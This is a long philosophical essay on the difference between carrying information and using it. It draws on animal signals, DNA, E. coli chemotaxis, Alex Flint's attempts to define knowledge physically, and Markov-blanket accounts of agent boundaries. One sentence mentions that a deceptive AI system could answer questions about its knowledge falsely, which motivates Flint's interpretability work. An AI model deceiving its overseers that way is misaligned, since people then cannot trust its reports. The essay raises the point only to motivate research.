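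If the vervets had merely grown used to a noise, they should have responded less to other calls that sounded like it. They seem instead to have learned that one monkey was unreliable about other groups. Vervets also respond appropriately to the alarm calls of superb starlings, which sound nothing like their own, and young vervets learn to do this sooner if they hear the birds more often. The starlings' calls probably did not evolve to influence monkeys.

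Owren and Rendall can accommodate learned responses, and in earlier work they said that some calls affect listeners because of what has usually followed them. If so, the correlation between a call and what follows it helps explain why the listener reacts, and Dretske's bird uses information about butterflies in the same way. The disagreement therefore looks largely verbal. The critics are right that some sounds affect listeners for reasons that have little to do with any correlation, and right to doubt that a monkey must intend to inform anyone. Cheney and Seyfarth found little evidence that callers take account of what their listeners know.

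Manipulation and information can also coexist in one system of signals. Suppose a monkey loses one unit of food by running from an alarm, but the equivalent of 50 by ignoring a real predator. Running is then the better choice on average as long as more than one alarm in 50 is genuine, so callers could deceive their listeners most of the time without making them stop listening. Fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari exploit a similar imbalance. They often warn meerkats about real predators, but they sometimes give false alarms and eat the food the meerkats drop as they run.

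The information a listener gets from a vervet's call also depends on context. In 2015 Tabitha Price and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, confirmed that vervets' alarm calls differ acoustically, but also found similar calls in fights between monkeys. A monkey that hears a bark and can see a fight probably learns something different from one that only hears the bark.

### Genes as messages

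Inheritance may be the best case for saying that information literally passes from a sender to a receiver. Biologists often say that genes carry information about an organism's traits, but if that only means that genes correlate with traits, many other things carry information too. The temperature of the nest determines the sex of many turtles, so it carries information about the hatchling. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall responded by looking at what passes from parent to offspring instead of how the offspring develops. In "The Transmission Sense of Information", they proposed that an object conveys information if it has the function of reducing an observer's uncertainty by means of its sequence. Unlike nest temperature, DNA has the features that an engineer would want for this. It is compact and stable, cells can copy it easily, and it can take almost any sequence.

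Shannon's measure applies readily to DNA. Each position in the sequence can hold any of four bases, so it can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A human child inherits roughly one new error per hundred million positions, so nearly all of this information is passed on each generation. The calculation doesn't depend on what any gene is for, just as Weaver's telegraph clerk pays no attention to what a telegram means. It therefore doesn't show that genes represent traits, but Bergstrom and Rosvall's argument doesn't require it to.

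Inheritance slightly resembles the conduit metaphor because the parents' DNA physically enters the offspring. The DNA sequence produces nothing until molecular machinery reads it, but the egg supplies that machinery too. Coyne suggests that language is similar, since people learn the code while communicating and so acquire the means of decoding along with the messages. This qualifies Reddy's account, in which the receiver must already have the alternatives and the code. When sender and receiver have the same apparatus, reconstruction can be so reliable that it is hard to distinguish from delivery.

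The definition mentions an observer, and it is odd to say that a fertilised egg is uncertain about anything. One can treat the uncertainty as a probability distribution over the sequences the egg might have received, but the definition still refers to a function. Lean counts Bergstrom and Rosvall, along with Seyfarth and colleagues and the later Dretske, among a large group who treat information as something that an agent, or something like one, exploits for a purpose. On this reading, anyone who defends transmission is also making a claim about the use of information.

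### Experiments that could separate the views

One can test the conduit model by sending the same signal to different receivers. If they learn different things from it, the signal alone doesn't contain what they learn. The chess example suggests that this often happens. The model is still a good approximation of communication between people who share a language and most of their background knowledge, which may be why it seems so natural.

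Testing for transmission requires changing the source. Lean describes the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. If someone in Boston had hung one lantern instead of two, the watchers would have reached a different conclusion, so the steeple transmitted something to them. Changing the picture on one of Dretske's two televisions would not affect the other. One television can therefore carry information about the other without receiving anything from it. Shannon's mutual information can't distinguish this case from the lanterns, because it depends only on the probabilities.

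To resolve the dispute over animal signals, it would help to have an experiment that separates a call's sound from what it predicts. As young vervets grew up, researchers could play them an arbitrary tone before eagles appeared, and recorded eagle alarms when no eagle was coming. If information guides the vervets' responses, they should learn to take cover at the tone and eventually ignore the alarms. If the sound of the alarm affects them directly, they should keep reacting to it. The starlings provide a natural version of the first half of this experiment, and the result favours the information account. For the second half, there are only Cheney and Seyfarth's repeated recordings, a brief trial with adults that had already spent years learning what each call usually meant.

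## What separates using information from merely containing it

A young vervet that learned to take cover at a tone would be using what the tone predicts. A tape recorder in the vervet's tree would store every tone and every eagle's cry, and might carry more information about eagles than the vervet does, but it wouldn't use any. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint tried to state this difference in terms of physics in a series of posts. Flint wanted a way to find out what an AI system knows by examining its internals, because a deceptive system could answer questions falsely.

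### Four definitions of accumulating knowledge

Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it would mean for knowledge to build up in one part of it. The answer can't take agents, computers or beliefs for granted. Flint tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

A region can gain knowledge of its surroundings without coming to look more like them. The simplest idea, that knowledge builds up through such resemblance, fits a sheet of paper on which a ship's crew draw a coastline. But the crew could store the same map as a computer file, and the charges in the computer's memory look nothing like a coast. Someone who examined the memory at a single moment, without knowing the code, couldn't recognise the map.

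Mutual information doesn't depend on how the information is encoded. If we ran the container many times, with an object in a different place each time, and let a computer with a camera find it, the computer's memory would vary with the object's position, however the computer represented it. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case, where each photon may shift an electron or break a chemical bond. In principle, the case could carry as much information about the object as the memory does. By the same reasoning, a rock in orbit picks up a great deal of information about human affairs from light reflected off the Earth.

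One reader replied that the amount of information depends on what else affects the rock. Suppose a mark appears when either a flash from Earth or an unrelated disturbance occurs, but not both, and the disturbance occurs at random half the time. The mark then appears half the time whether or not there was a flash, so by itself it carries no information about the flash. Real disturbances are unlikely to hide the light so completely, and Flint needs only some correlation to remain. Still, the rock may carry much less information about human affairs than the example suggests.

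To exclude stray marks like these, Flint next counts only information in a "digital abstraction layer", a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but to predict the computer's next step you only need to know whether each cell is high or low.

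But a camera that records everything also has a digital memory, and it would score higher than a person who watches the same scene, forgets most of it and learns how to get around. By the data processing inequality, analysing the recording can't add to the information it carries about the scene. If a computer replaced a year of video with a compact model of how the people in it behave, it would lose information by this measure, even though it would seem to know more.

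In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. One example is a go-kart whose computer sees a right turn ahead and prepares for it. If someone froze the world and swapped in a left turn, the kart would take that turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. The swap wouldn't affect a cruder kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself. Flint suggests that a system has accumulated knowledge to the extent that "kidnapping" it into a different environment makes it do worse than if it had been there from the start. Under this definition, a camera's recordings alone don't count as knowledge, because fitting the crude kart with a recorder doesn't change how it drives.

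The kidnapping test resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, but it measures performance instead of survival. Like scrambling a system's starting state, it can miss the information a bacterium picks up as it swims.

In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Because nobody's actions ever depend on it, this definition implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, even though a visitor could have watched the map taking shape.

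### Whether the rock knows anything

Another reader accepted the counterexamples but kept the definition of knowledge as mutual information. On this view, the rock does know about human affairs, and how much it knows depends on how finely one describes it. An atom-by-atom description includes traces of everything that has affected the rock, while a description of it as an ordinary object includes only such things as its rough composition and the history of its largest cracks.

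Flint agreed that someone might extract all this from the rock, but was looking for information that is also ready for action. Flint and the reader seem to disagree mainly about the word "knowledge". The reader means what other writers call carrying information, while Flint means something between carrying information and using it, since the map on the sinking ship was ready to use even though nobody used it.

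Readiness is hard to measure. A reader commenting on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that Flint's defence of the map applies equally to the camera, because someone could retrieve its recordings and find them accurate. The reader suggested that the difference lies in how much work remains before the information can be used. A helmsman can steer by a map almost at once, while someone with 10,000 hours of video taken from ships would need more than a year just to watch it before they could steer by it.

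The same reader offered a more exact account of using a map. A helmsman uses the map's information about the coast if four things are true:

1. Changing the map would change how the helmsman steers.
2. Without the map, the ship would reach its destination in fewer of the situations it might face.
3. Seeing the coast as well as the map would help only a little.
4. Seeing the coast would help much more if there were no map.

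The last two conditions are useful because they tie the map's value to the coast. A letter from the ship's owner might also change the steering and help the ship arrive, but seeing the coast might be just as helpful whether or not the helmsman had the letter. However, the account requires a destination, and the reader couldn't tell how to apply it to a helmsman on the other side of the world who has no reason to consult this map.

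Flint was reluctant to make knowledge relative to a reader or a goal. Suppose an alien object arrives inscribed with a theory of spaceship design that any intelligent species could decipher. It seems objectively different from a recorder that drifted through space collecting data, even if a sufficiently intelligent being could derive the same theory from the data. One could compare how much computation each requires, but someone would still have to specify what the computation is for. Flint ended the series without a satisfactory definition of knowledge, concluding only that information is necessary but not sufficient for it.

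### Ramsey's challenge

A state may carry information and cause action without being used as information. When a stimulus sets off a response, each link in the chain between them usually carries information about the stimulus, just because it depends on the link before. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 2007 that Dretske's account doesn't distinguish states that inform a system from states that are merely links in such a chain.

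Dretske's test is whether a state came to control behaviour because of what it indicates. According to Ganson, Ramsey replies that we often choose things because they make other things more likely, without getting any information from them. Someone who wants a shady porch may plant a tree beside it because that makes afternoon shade more likely, but the tree doesn't inform anyone about the shade. Similarly, a gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, but its job is to strike the cartridge. Ramsey thinks the sensory states that set off simple reflexes are like the firing pin. He allows that such states can work as information when they take part in learning or inference.

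Many philosophers respond by requiring that a representation be able to operate without the stimulus that normally produces it, as when someone lies in bed and plans tomorrow's route. Ganson thinks this excludes too much. He turns his point about the success of inflexible responses into a test, which is to change the information a state carries, keep its effects the same, and see whether the behaviour still succeeds. For example, some plants use the length of the night to flower in the right season. When growers use lamps to mislead them, the plants' light-sensitive proteins still trigger flowering in the usual way, but at the wrong time of year.

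Ganson says a firing pin has no such role, because information is irrelevant to whether a gun achieves its purpose. But this depends on how one describes the purpose. Suppose a gun is supposed to fire when its owner wants it to. Leaving it where a child can reach it could break the correlation between the trigger and the owner's wishes. The pin would work as before, but the gun would serve its purpose badly, so the pin seems to pass Ganson's test.

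The test is also hard to apply to the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light. The pupil has to match the light itself, not some further condition that the light indicates, so there is no further correlation to break. Ganson still thinks the signal from the eye conveys information, but this conclusion rests on the structure of sender, signal and receiver that the reflex shares with other reflexes, not on the test.

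### Michael Wheeler's two conditions

Michael Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, also relies on structure. He worries that an animal's body and surroundings may explain much of the flexible behaviour that people usually attribute to representations in its brain. Flexible behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that a neural state is a representation. He adds two conditions, which he calls arbitrariness and homuncularity.

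A state is arbitrary in this sense if its role depends on the information it carries and not on its other physical properties. The firing pin doesn't meet this condition because it works by being hard and moving fast. A rubber pin could carry just as much information about the trigger, but it wouldn't fire the gun. The protein that sets off tumbling in *E. coli* comes closer to meeting it. Amino acids and sugars bind to different receptors, but the motors respond to all of them through the level of this one protein. A different molecule could presumably have done the same job if the motors had evolved to respond to it.

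Almost anything is replaceable if you can also change the parts around it. For example, a gunsmith could replace the firing pin with an electrical pulse by using cartridges that a pulse can set off. So arbitrariness doesn't seem to be enough for using information unless something in the system also has the job of responding to the information the state carries.

In *Minimal Representing* (2008), Michael Wheeler calls a system homuncular when it divides into a hierarchy of communicating modules, each with a well-defined part of the overall task. The word comes from "homunculus", a little man inside the head, though each module does only a simple job. States in such a system can work as information because specialised subsystems use them.

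He gives the example of Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić described in 1991. When Toto keeps detecting objects on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records a "right-wall". It stores these landmarks as connected points in a network, which it later uses to find a path. So a record of a wall affects Toto's movements through a process that uses such records to plan routes.

This condition fails in a system whose parts all continually influence one another. When five people carry a piano down a narrow staircase, how hard each one pushes depends from second to second on what the other four are doing. Nobody could identify one person's push as the signal and another person as its reader. Philosophers call this mutual influence continuous reciprocal causation. The more of it there is in a nervous system, the harder it is to find stable parts with definite jobs. In 2001 Michael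 Wheeler discussed the bet that biological nervous systems don't work this way.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objected that the mechanisms behind real-time action do work this way. He also thought that homuncular systems had to operate "off-line", detached from current perception and action, which would make them unsuitable for explaining how someone returns a serve. Michael Wheeler answers the second point with a robot whose vision is modelled on a fly's. Its modules guide it as it moves, so they are never detached from what it is sensing and doing.

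He concedes more on the first point, accepting that continuous reciprocal causation may underlie some real-time action and that, where it does, there are no representations to find. But he sees no good reason to think it underlies all such action, and he doubts that it could explain by itself how an animal responds to what is relevant in a situation. He suggests that an animal has many special-purpose mechanisms, some of them homuncular, and that continuous reciprocal causation governs the transitions between them.

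Whether Gallagher is right depends on how brains work. But even if he is, it follows only that such systems contain no representations of Michael Wheeler's kind. The piano carriers still use information about the stairs, since they would drop the piano if the stairs were not where they took them to be. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test applies to the whole group, so nobody has to identify a signal and a reader inside it.

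### How much information *E. coli* gathers and uses

When two variables influence each other, researchers can sometimes still separate the contributions. A bacterium swimming in an attractant gradient responds to the concentration it meets, but its swimming also changes that concentration. Its swimming would therefore share mutual information with the changes in concentration even if the cell ignored attractants altogether. For this reason, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, split the mutual information into two flows, one in each direction. A cell can climb the gradient only if information flows from concentration to swimming.

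They measured how much information reaches the enzyme that the receptors control. They fixed cells in place, repeatedly raised and lowered the attractant by a tenth, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the enzyme's activity in 442 cells. In 262 cells they also measured how much the activity fluctuated when the attractant stayed constant. They combined these results with the tracks of swimming cells to calculate how fast a typical cell gets information about changes in concentration.

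This rate is 0.22 bits per second times g², where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. The cells' average speed up the gradient was about 4.3g micrometres per second. For three of the gradients they tested, this gives:

| Distance over which the attractant rises about 2.7-fold | Information per second | Time to gain one bit | Average speed up the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.002 bits | 7.6 minutes | 0.4 μm/s |
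| 5 mm | 0.009 bits | 1.9 minutes | 0.9 μm/s |
| 2.5 mm | 0.035 bits | 28 seconds | 1.7 μm/s |

A cell would need about one bit per second to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. It gets far less but can still make progress because it makes so many decisions. Similarly, a warm-or-cold sensor that was right 56% of the time would supply only about 0.01 bits per reading, but someone who bet on a thousand of its readings would very probably win more bets than they lost.

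Mattingly and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb with a given amount of information. If v is its average speed up the gradient, v₀ its swimming speed and I its information rate in bits per second, then

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D).

Here D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles. For a typical cell, F is about 0.53, and 0.01 bits per second would let it climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

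The cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information their enzymes carried. Because that maximum is proportional to the square root of the information, an ideal cell could have climbed just as fast with 0.66², or about 44%, of the bits. The rest either never reached the motors or didn't affect them in the best way. This is still impressive, because the ideal response depends on how the concentration is changing at each instant, which a real cell can only estimate by comparing measurements over time.

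But the cells gather much less information than they could. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much information an ideal cell could get from the random arrival of attractant molecules at its receptors. Real cells captured at most about 1.4% of it in very shallow gradients, and about 10% in the steepest gradient considered. Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell. They suggest that reducing this noise might take too much energy, or that the receptors have to serve other purposes, such as working across a wide range of concentrations. The group published the final version in 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

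*Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) uses a cell's flagellar motors as natural reporters of the signal that reaches them. In weak gradients, the estimated information on the sensory side was at most 0.04 bits, considerably less than the motor side could convey, so the motors don't seem to be the bottleneck.

By the square-root rule, a hundred times as much information would let a cell climb at most ten times as fast. The real advantage may be smaller. In the group's simulations, reported by Endres (2026) in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, an ideal cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules climbed only a few times faster than a realistic one.

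Endres's *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) offers a reason why noise may do so little harm. A bacterium controls the length of its runs but not their direction, so errors make some runs too long and others too short, and in shallow gradients these errors largely cancel out. An amoeba compares the concentrations at its two ends and picks a direction, so its errors send it the wrong way. The cancellation must have limits, because by Mattingly and colleagues' formula a cell with no information can't climb a gradient at all. Endres's argument assumes shallow gradients and additive noise.

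More information doesn't always help, either. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, modelled a cell that tries to stay near a peak of attractant. They measured the information that flows from the attractant to the cell's sensor, A, and from the sensor through the cell's movement back to what it senses next, B. In shallow gradients, how tightly the cell stays near the peak is proportional to

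A / [½(x + 1/x)], where x = √((2B + 1)² − 1).

Increasing A always helps, but increasing B helps only until x reaches 1, when B is about 0.21 nats over the time that the sensor's state lasts. If B rises to 1 nat while A stays the same, performance falls to 63% of its best value, and at 2 nats it falls to 39%. The cell's movements then follow its sensor so closely that they also follow the sensor's random errors. Das and ten Wolde found a similar relationship in simulated *E. coli* in shallow gradients, without adjusting any parameters to fit it.

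### The rock, the camera and the map

Flint's rock, camera and map have no comparable behaviour to measure, but one can still apply the earlier accounts to them:

| | Dretske: does it control behaviour because of what it indicates? | Zurek: does its holder use it to gain work? | Kolchinsky and Wolpert: would scrambling it make the system persist less well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
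| Camera that records everything | No | No, and clearing the memory takes work | No |
| Map that nobody used | No, though information guided the person who drew it | No | No |

All three accounts agree here because they are about use. None of them can distinguish the map from the rock by the map's readiness, since readiness concerns what someone could do with the map. This isn't necessarily a fault. Dretske would still say that the map carries information about the coast, and that this is its function because the crew drew it for that purpose.

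The accounts disagree once the information affects what the system does. Suppose an engineer connects the camera to a motor that turns a solar panel towards the brightest part of the sky. Scrambling what the camera registers would now leave its battery flat, so the camera passes Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test if a flat battery counts as failing to persist. It also gains energy from what it registers, which is the kind of benefit Zurek had in mind, although his formula covers only work drawn from heat at one temperature. Dretske would still deny that the camera uses information, for the same reason as with the thermostat.

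The map would pass Dretske's test more easily if the crew had steered by it and avoided a reef. They had learned to read maps, so Dretske could say that information guided them, and a scrambled map might have wrecked the ship. But the map would have done nothing without the crew. If we count the ship and everyone on board as the system, it passes the test, but the map alone still fails.

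## Where the information-using system ends and its surroundings begin

As the ship's map shows, any account of using information has to separate the user from the surroundings that the information is about. Most people would draw the boundary at the membrane for a bacterium and at the skin for a bird. That kind of boundary is harder to justify when someone keeps information outside the body.

Suppose a hiker can no longer form lasting memories. Every evening she hangs her food in one of two trees to keep it from bears and writes in a notebook which tree she chose. In the morning she reads the entry and climbs that tree. She is too weak to climb both, so if the entry is wrong, she starves. A bird that hides food keeps the same kind of information in its brain. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used a similar case to argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind.

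### Boundaries that the accounts take for granted

Dretske counts a movement as behaviour only if its main cause is inside the animal, so his theory assumes a boundary between the animal and its surroundings. If the notebook is outside the hiker, the entry is an external event that triggers her climb. If the notebook is part of her, the entry is an internal state that controls her movements because of what it indicates, which is close to what Dretske means by a belief. He starts from rats and birds, whose boundaries nobody disputes, and his theory gives no way to decide between these two descriptions.

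Hartle requires only that an IGUS be an approximately localised subsystem. A hiker meets this requirement about equally well with or without a notebook in her pocket, and Hartle also accepts ant colonies, whose members may be many metres apart. Wheeler's system is larger and includes the observer, a measuring device and the people who help establish what its results mean. On his view, the notebook could be part of the equipment, but the hiker and her notebook would not be enough because nobody else reads the entries, and he doesn't say how many people are needed.

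Recent work often stipulates the boundary. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), a mathematical study of which agents survive, divides its models into agents and a shared environment. Elshatlawy and colleagues list a boundary among the parts of a minimal observer, and for a thermostat they place it between the controller and the air in the room. But they also hold that observers impose boundaries, and that without an observer there is no clear distinction between inside and outside. This looks circular, because an observer that imposes a boundary must already have one. Another observer could have drawn it, but that wouldn't explain how that observer got its own.

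### Searching for the division with the most semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that, instead of stipulating the boundary, we could try many ways of dividing the world into system and environment and keep those in which the system has a lot of semantic information, the information that helps it persist. A physical system would then be an agent to the extent that it had a lot of this information. They left the details for later work, including which of their measures to maximise.

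The choice of measure matters for the hiker. Suppose the entries are always right, and consider only the information about which tree has the food:

| What counts as the system | Stored semantic information at dawn | Semantic information observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Hiker and notebook | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When the hiker wakes, her brain carries no information about the tree. If she alone is the system, she acquires the bit by reading the notebook. If the notebook is also part of the system, the system already had the bit, and reading only moves it from one part to another. A search for stored information would therefore count the notebook as part of the system, but a search for observed information would not.

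A search for the highest total also favors groups over their members. The invented forager from earlier had one bit of semantic information, worth 5 bits of viability. Two such foragers in separate fields, counted as a single system, have two bits worth 10, so the pair would score higher than either forager alone, and three foragers higher than two. Dividing by the mutual information doesn't help, because the ratio is the same for one forager as for two. The search would need a further requirement, perhaps that the parts of a system depend on one another. The search does avoid selecting the whole world, which has no environment to carry information about.

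A system can also stay alive because its environment has information about it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If the person alone is the system, the device is part of the environment. They propose measuring the environment's useful information by the flow of information from the system to the environment. If the person and the device form one system, the same flow is internal, like the signals by which a healthy body regulates itself.

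### Individuals that carry information forward in time

Biologists face a similar problem with ant colonies, in which most workers never reproduce, and with viruses, which can't reproduce without a host cell. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure for finding individuals that would work even for visitors to a planet with unfamiliar life. They propose that an individual is a system that carries information from its past into its future. Let S_n be the state of a candidate system at one step and E_n the state of everything else. The system's autonomy is

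A* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n),

the information that its present state carries about its next one. Its non-closure is

nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n | S_n),

the information that the surroundings add about its next state for someone who already knows its present one. To find the boundary, one starts with a small system and adds variables for as long as this makes the system better at predicting its future.

For the hiker, take one step to run from bedtime, when she has forgotten which tree she chose, to the moment when she starts to climb. Again considering only the choice of tree, the measures are:

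| Candidate system | Autonomy A* | Non-closure nC |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Hiker and notebook | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hiker and food | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hiker, notebook and food | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Adding the notebook to the system helps, and adding the food after that makes no difference, so the procedure stops with the notebook inside. If we had added the food first, the procedure would have stopped there and left the notebook out. The notebook entry always matches the position of the food, so someone who only watches can't tell which of the two guides her.

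An experimenter could easily test this, since changing the entry overnight would send the hiker up the other tree, while moving the food would not. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) builds this kind of test into a theory of individuals in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. The theory starts from the problem that two identical patterns carry the same information, so no measure of their contents can show that there are two individuals. Changing one of them can show this, because the change affects only that pattern's future.

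Doubrovinski imagines replacing the contents of one region with every possible alternative and running the rule forward each time. A later region counts as receiving information from the first if a short program can locate that later region and if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, its contents identify the replacement to within k bits. Two regions are separate if changes in one leave almost no information in the other. Requiring a short program prevents anyone from assembling an "individual" out of whichever scattered cells happen to contain the information.

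Someone still has to choose k, and a different k may give a different number of individuals. Doubrovinski therefore examines the range of k over which a division holds. Under one well-known rule, in which a cell's next state depends on whether the sum over its neighbours is odd or even, a square pattern with sides of q cells turns into four separate individuals within q steps. Doubrovinski proves that this division holds over a range of k that grows in proportion to q², so the exact choice of k matters less for larger squares.

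Krakauer and colleagues' procedure also has a problem with size, because they prove that autonomy can never fall when a system grows. If we add a second hiker on another mountain, with her own notebook, the autonomy of the combined system rises from 1 bit to 2, although the hikers have nothing to do with each other. Krakauer and colleagues say that adding a second animal's limbs wouldn't improve our predictions of the first animal. That is true, but their formula measures how well the enlarged system can be predicted from itself. It seems more sensible to test whether an addition helps to predict what was already inside the system, which the first hiker's notebook does and the second hiker doesn't.

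They also hoped to distinguish a colony from a single organism. For this they use a second measure of autonomy,

A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n | E_n),

which counts only what the system's present state adds to what the surroundings already reveal about its future. They expect organisms to score high on A, and colonies to score high on the difference A* − A. The hiker with her notebook scores 0 on A and 1 bit on the difference, because anyone who knows where the food is can already predict her climb. By this standard she resembles a colony. But so does a bird that remembers where it hid its food, if we consider only that memory. The difference seems to detect information about the surroundings, which a colony may well have, rather than the presence of many members.

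### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a model from the rest. If μ stands for the internal variables, η for the external ones and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

Someone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing what lies outside it. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for networks in which arrows show what depends on what. In such a network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

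The hiker supplies an example with four variables. The food's position T influences the entry N, the entry influences what she has in mind M, and that determines which tree she climbs W:

T → N → M → W

Suppose she writes down the wrong tree one time in ten and misreads the entry one time in ten. The tree she has in mind is then the right one 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and her state of mind carries about 0.32 bits of information about the food's position. But someone who has seen the entry would learn nothing more about the food from her state of mind. If M is internal, the blanket consists of N, through which the world affects her, and W, through which she affects the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues call these sensory and active states. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) divides a machine and its surroundings in the same way, with control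 signals as the active states.

Friston's free energy principle uses Markov blankets to mark off living things. On this view, anything that persists with a blanket around it can be treated as inferring what lies beyond it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this confuses "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist.

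One reason is that a blanket can't tell us what is inside, because someone has to choose the internal variables before looking for it. The hiker's blanket depends on that choice, and also on how much detail the model includes:

| Model | Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → N → M → W | M | N and W | T |
| T → N → M → W | N | T and M | W |
| T → N → M → W | N and M | T and W | none |
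| T → N → eye → M → W | M | eye and W | T and N |

The notebook can be the hiker's sensory surface, part of her interior or part of the outside world, depending on the model. Adding her eye to the model moves the notebook from the sensory surface to the outside world, though neither she nor the notebook has changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues find the same dependence in Friston's best-known simulation, in which particles in a "primordial soup" form a blob with something like a membrane. Friston takes the eight most densely connected particles as the internal ones and identifies the blanket from those. He also counts only the electrochemical forces between particles and ignores the Newtonian ones.

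They use the knee-jerk reflex to show that a blanket may also be in the wrong place. A tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the spinal cord fire. If the brain's command is the internal variable, the firing of the spinal neurons is one of its effects, and the hammer is another cause of that effect. By Pearl's rule, the hammer is therefore part of the blanket around the command. A finer model, in which the hammer stretches a tendon and the tendon sends a signal, would remove the hammer from the blanket, but the result would again depend on the model.

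This seems a decisive objection to identifying an agent's boundary from the mathematics alone, but it doesn't show that Markov blankets are arbitrary. Once someone has chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether a proposed blanket screens off the inside from the outside, and it may fail to do so.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, found such a case. In this simulation, two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface, and one of them gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. The spots have fairly clear edges, which a computer program can trace. Pearson measured the average concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, and asked how far various things at the edge screened one from the other:

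| What one already knows about the edge | Information shared by core and ring |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 nats |
| Concentration of both chemicals at it | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flow made the inside and outside 73% more informative about each other. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so if you know the flow, learning one concentration helps you infer the other. Similarly, two strangers' ages may be unrelated, but if you know that the first is ten years older, you can work out either age from the other. Knowing the concentration at the edge made the inside and outside only 19% less informative about each other.

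A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius screened the spot from everything beyond it, so the statistical blanket and the visible edge are in different places. Pearson points out that a band of that thickness would do the same in any medium whose influences are short-range, so the screening is not evidence that a spot infers anything. The test used averages over the core and the ring. Another way of dividing the full simulation might still produce a blanket at the edge, but someone would have to find that division.

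Not all defenders of the free energy principle claim that blankets are physical edges. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that people have used blankets as tools and then drawn conclusions about reality, but see a continuum between the two uses rather than a sharp division. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses blankets only to redescribe systems already marked off by their own organisation, and denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent. Another reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling disputes between internalists and externalists about the mind. The table of the hiker's blankets supports that conclusion, since either side can find a blanket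 that suits it.

### How an observer picks out a system

So far the person looking for a boundary has stood outside the hiker and her surroundings, but an observer within the world also has to pick things out. In *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?*, Fields (2011) argues that an observer must be more than a point of view. It must already contain enough information to identify the system it is observing and to recognise which states that system can be in. For example, someone has to find a voltmeter before reading it.

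The hiker likewise has to recognise her notebook and remember how to use it. This knowledge is the same every morning, so it adds nothing to the mutual information between her and the food. A measure that counts only what varies between mornings will miss this knowledge, even though she needs it. Her need to recognise the notebook may also be a reason to treat the notebook as part of her surroundings, since a bird doesn't have to identify its own memory before using it.

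In *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014), the argument is that physics itself doesn't favour any boundary. If a whole consists of parts A and B, physicists write its total energy as

H = H_A + H_B + H_AB,

where H_AB is the energy of the interaction between the parts. If we draw the line elsewhere, the terms change, but the total doesn't, and neither does anything the whole will do. Someone who can interact only with the whole can't discover where its internal boundaries are, or whether it has any. Two observers could agree about every result and disagree about which object produced it.

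Fields adds an argument about black boxes, devices that people can test from outside but not open. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of tests can establish everything a black box will do, because a box with a hidden clock might behave the same way until tomorrow and then change. Fields concludes that an engineer also can't establish that the box is independent of everything else in the world. Its next output might depend on the engineer's heartbeat or the phase of the Moon, no matter how many tests the engineer runs.

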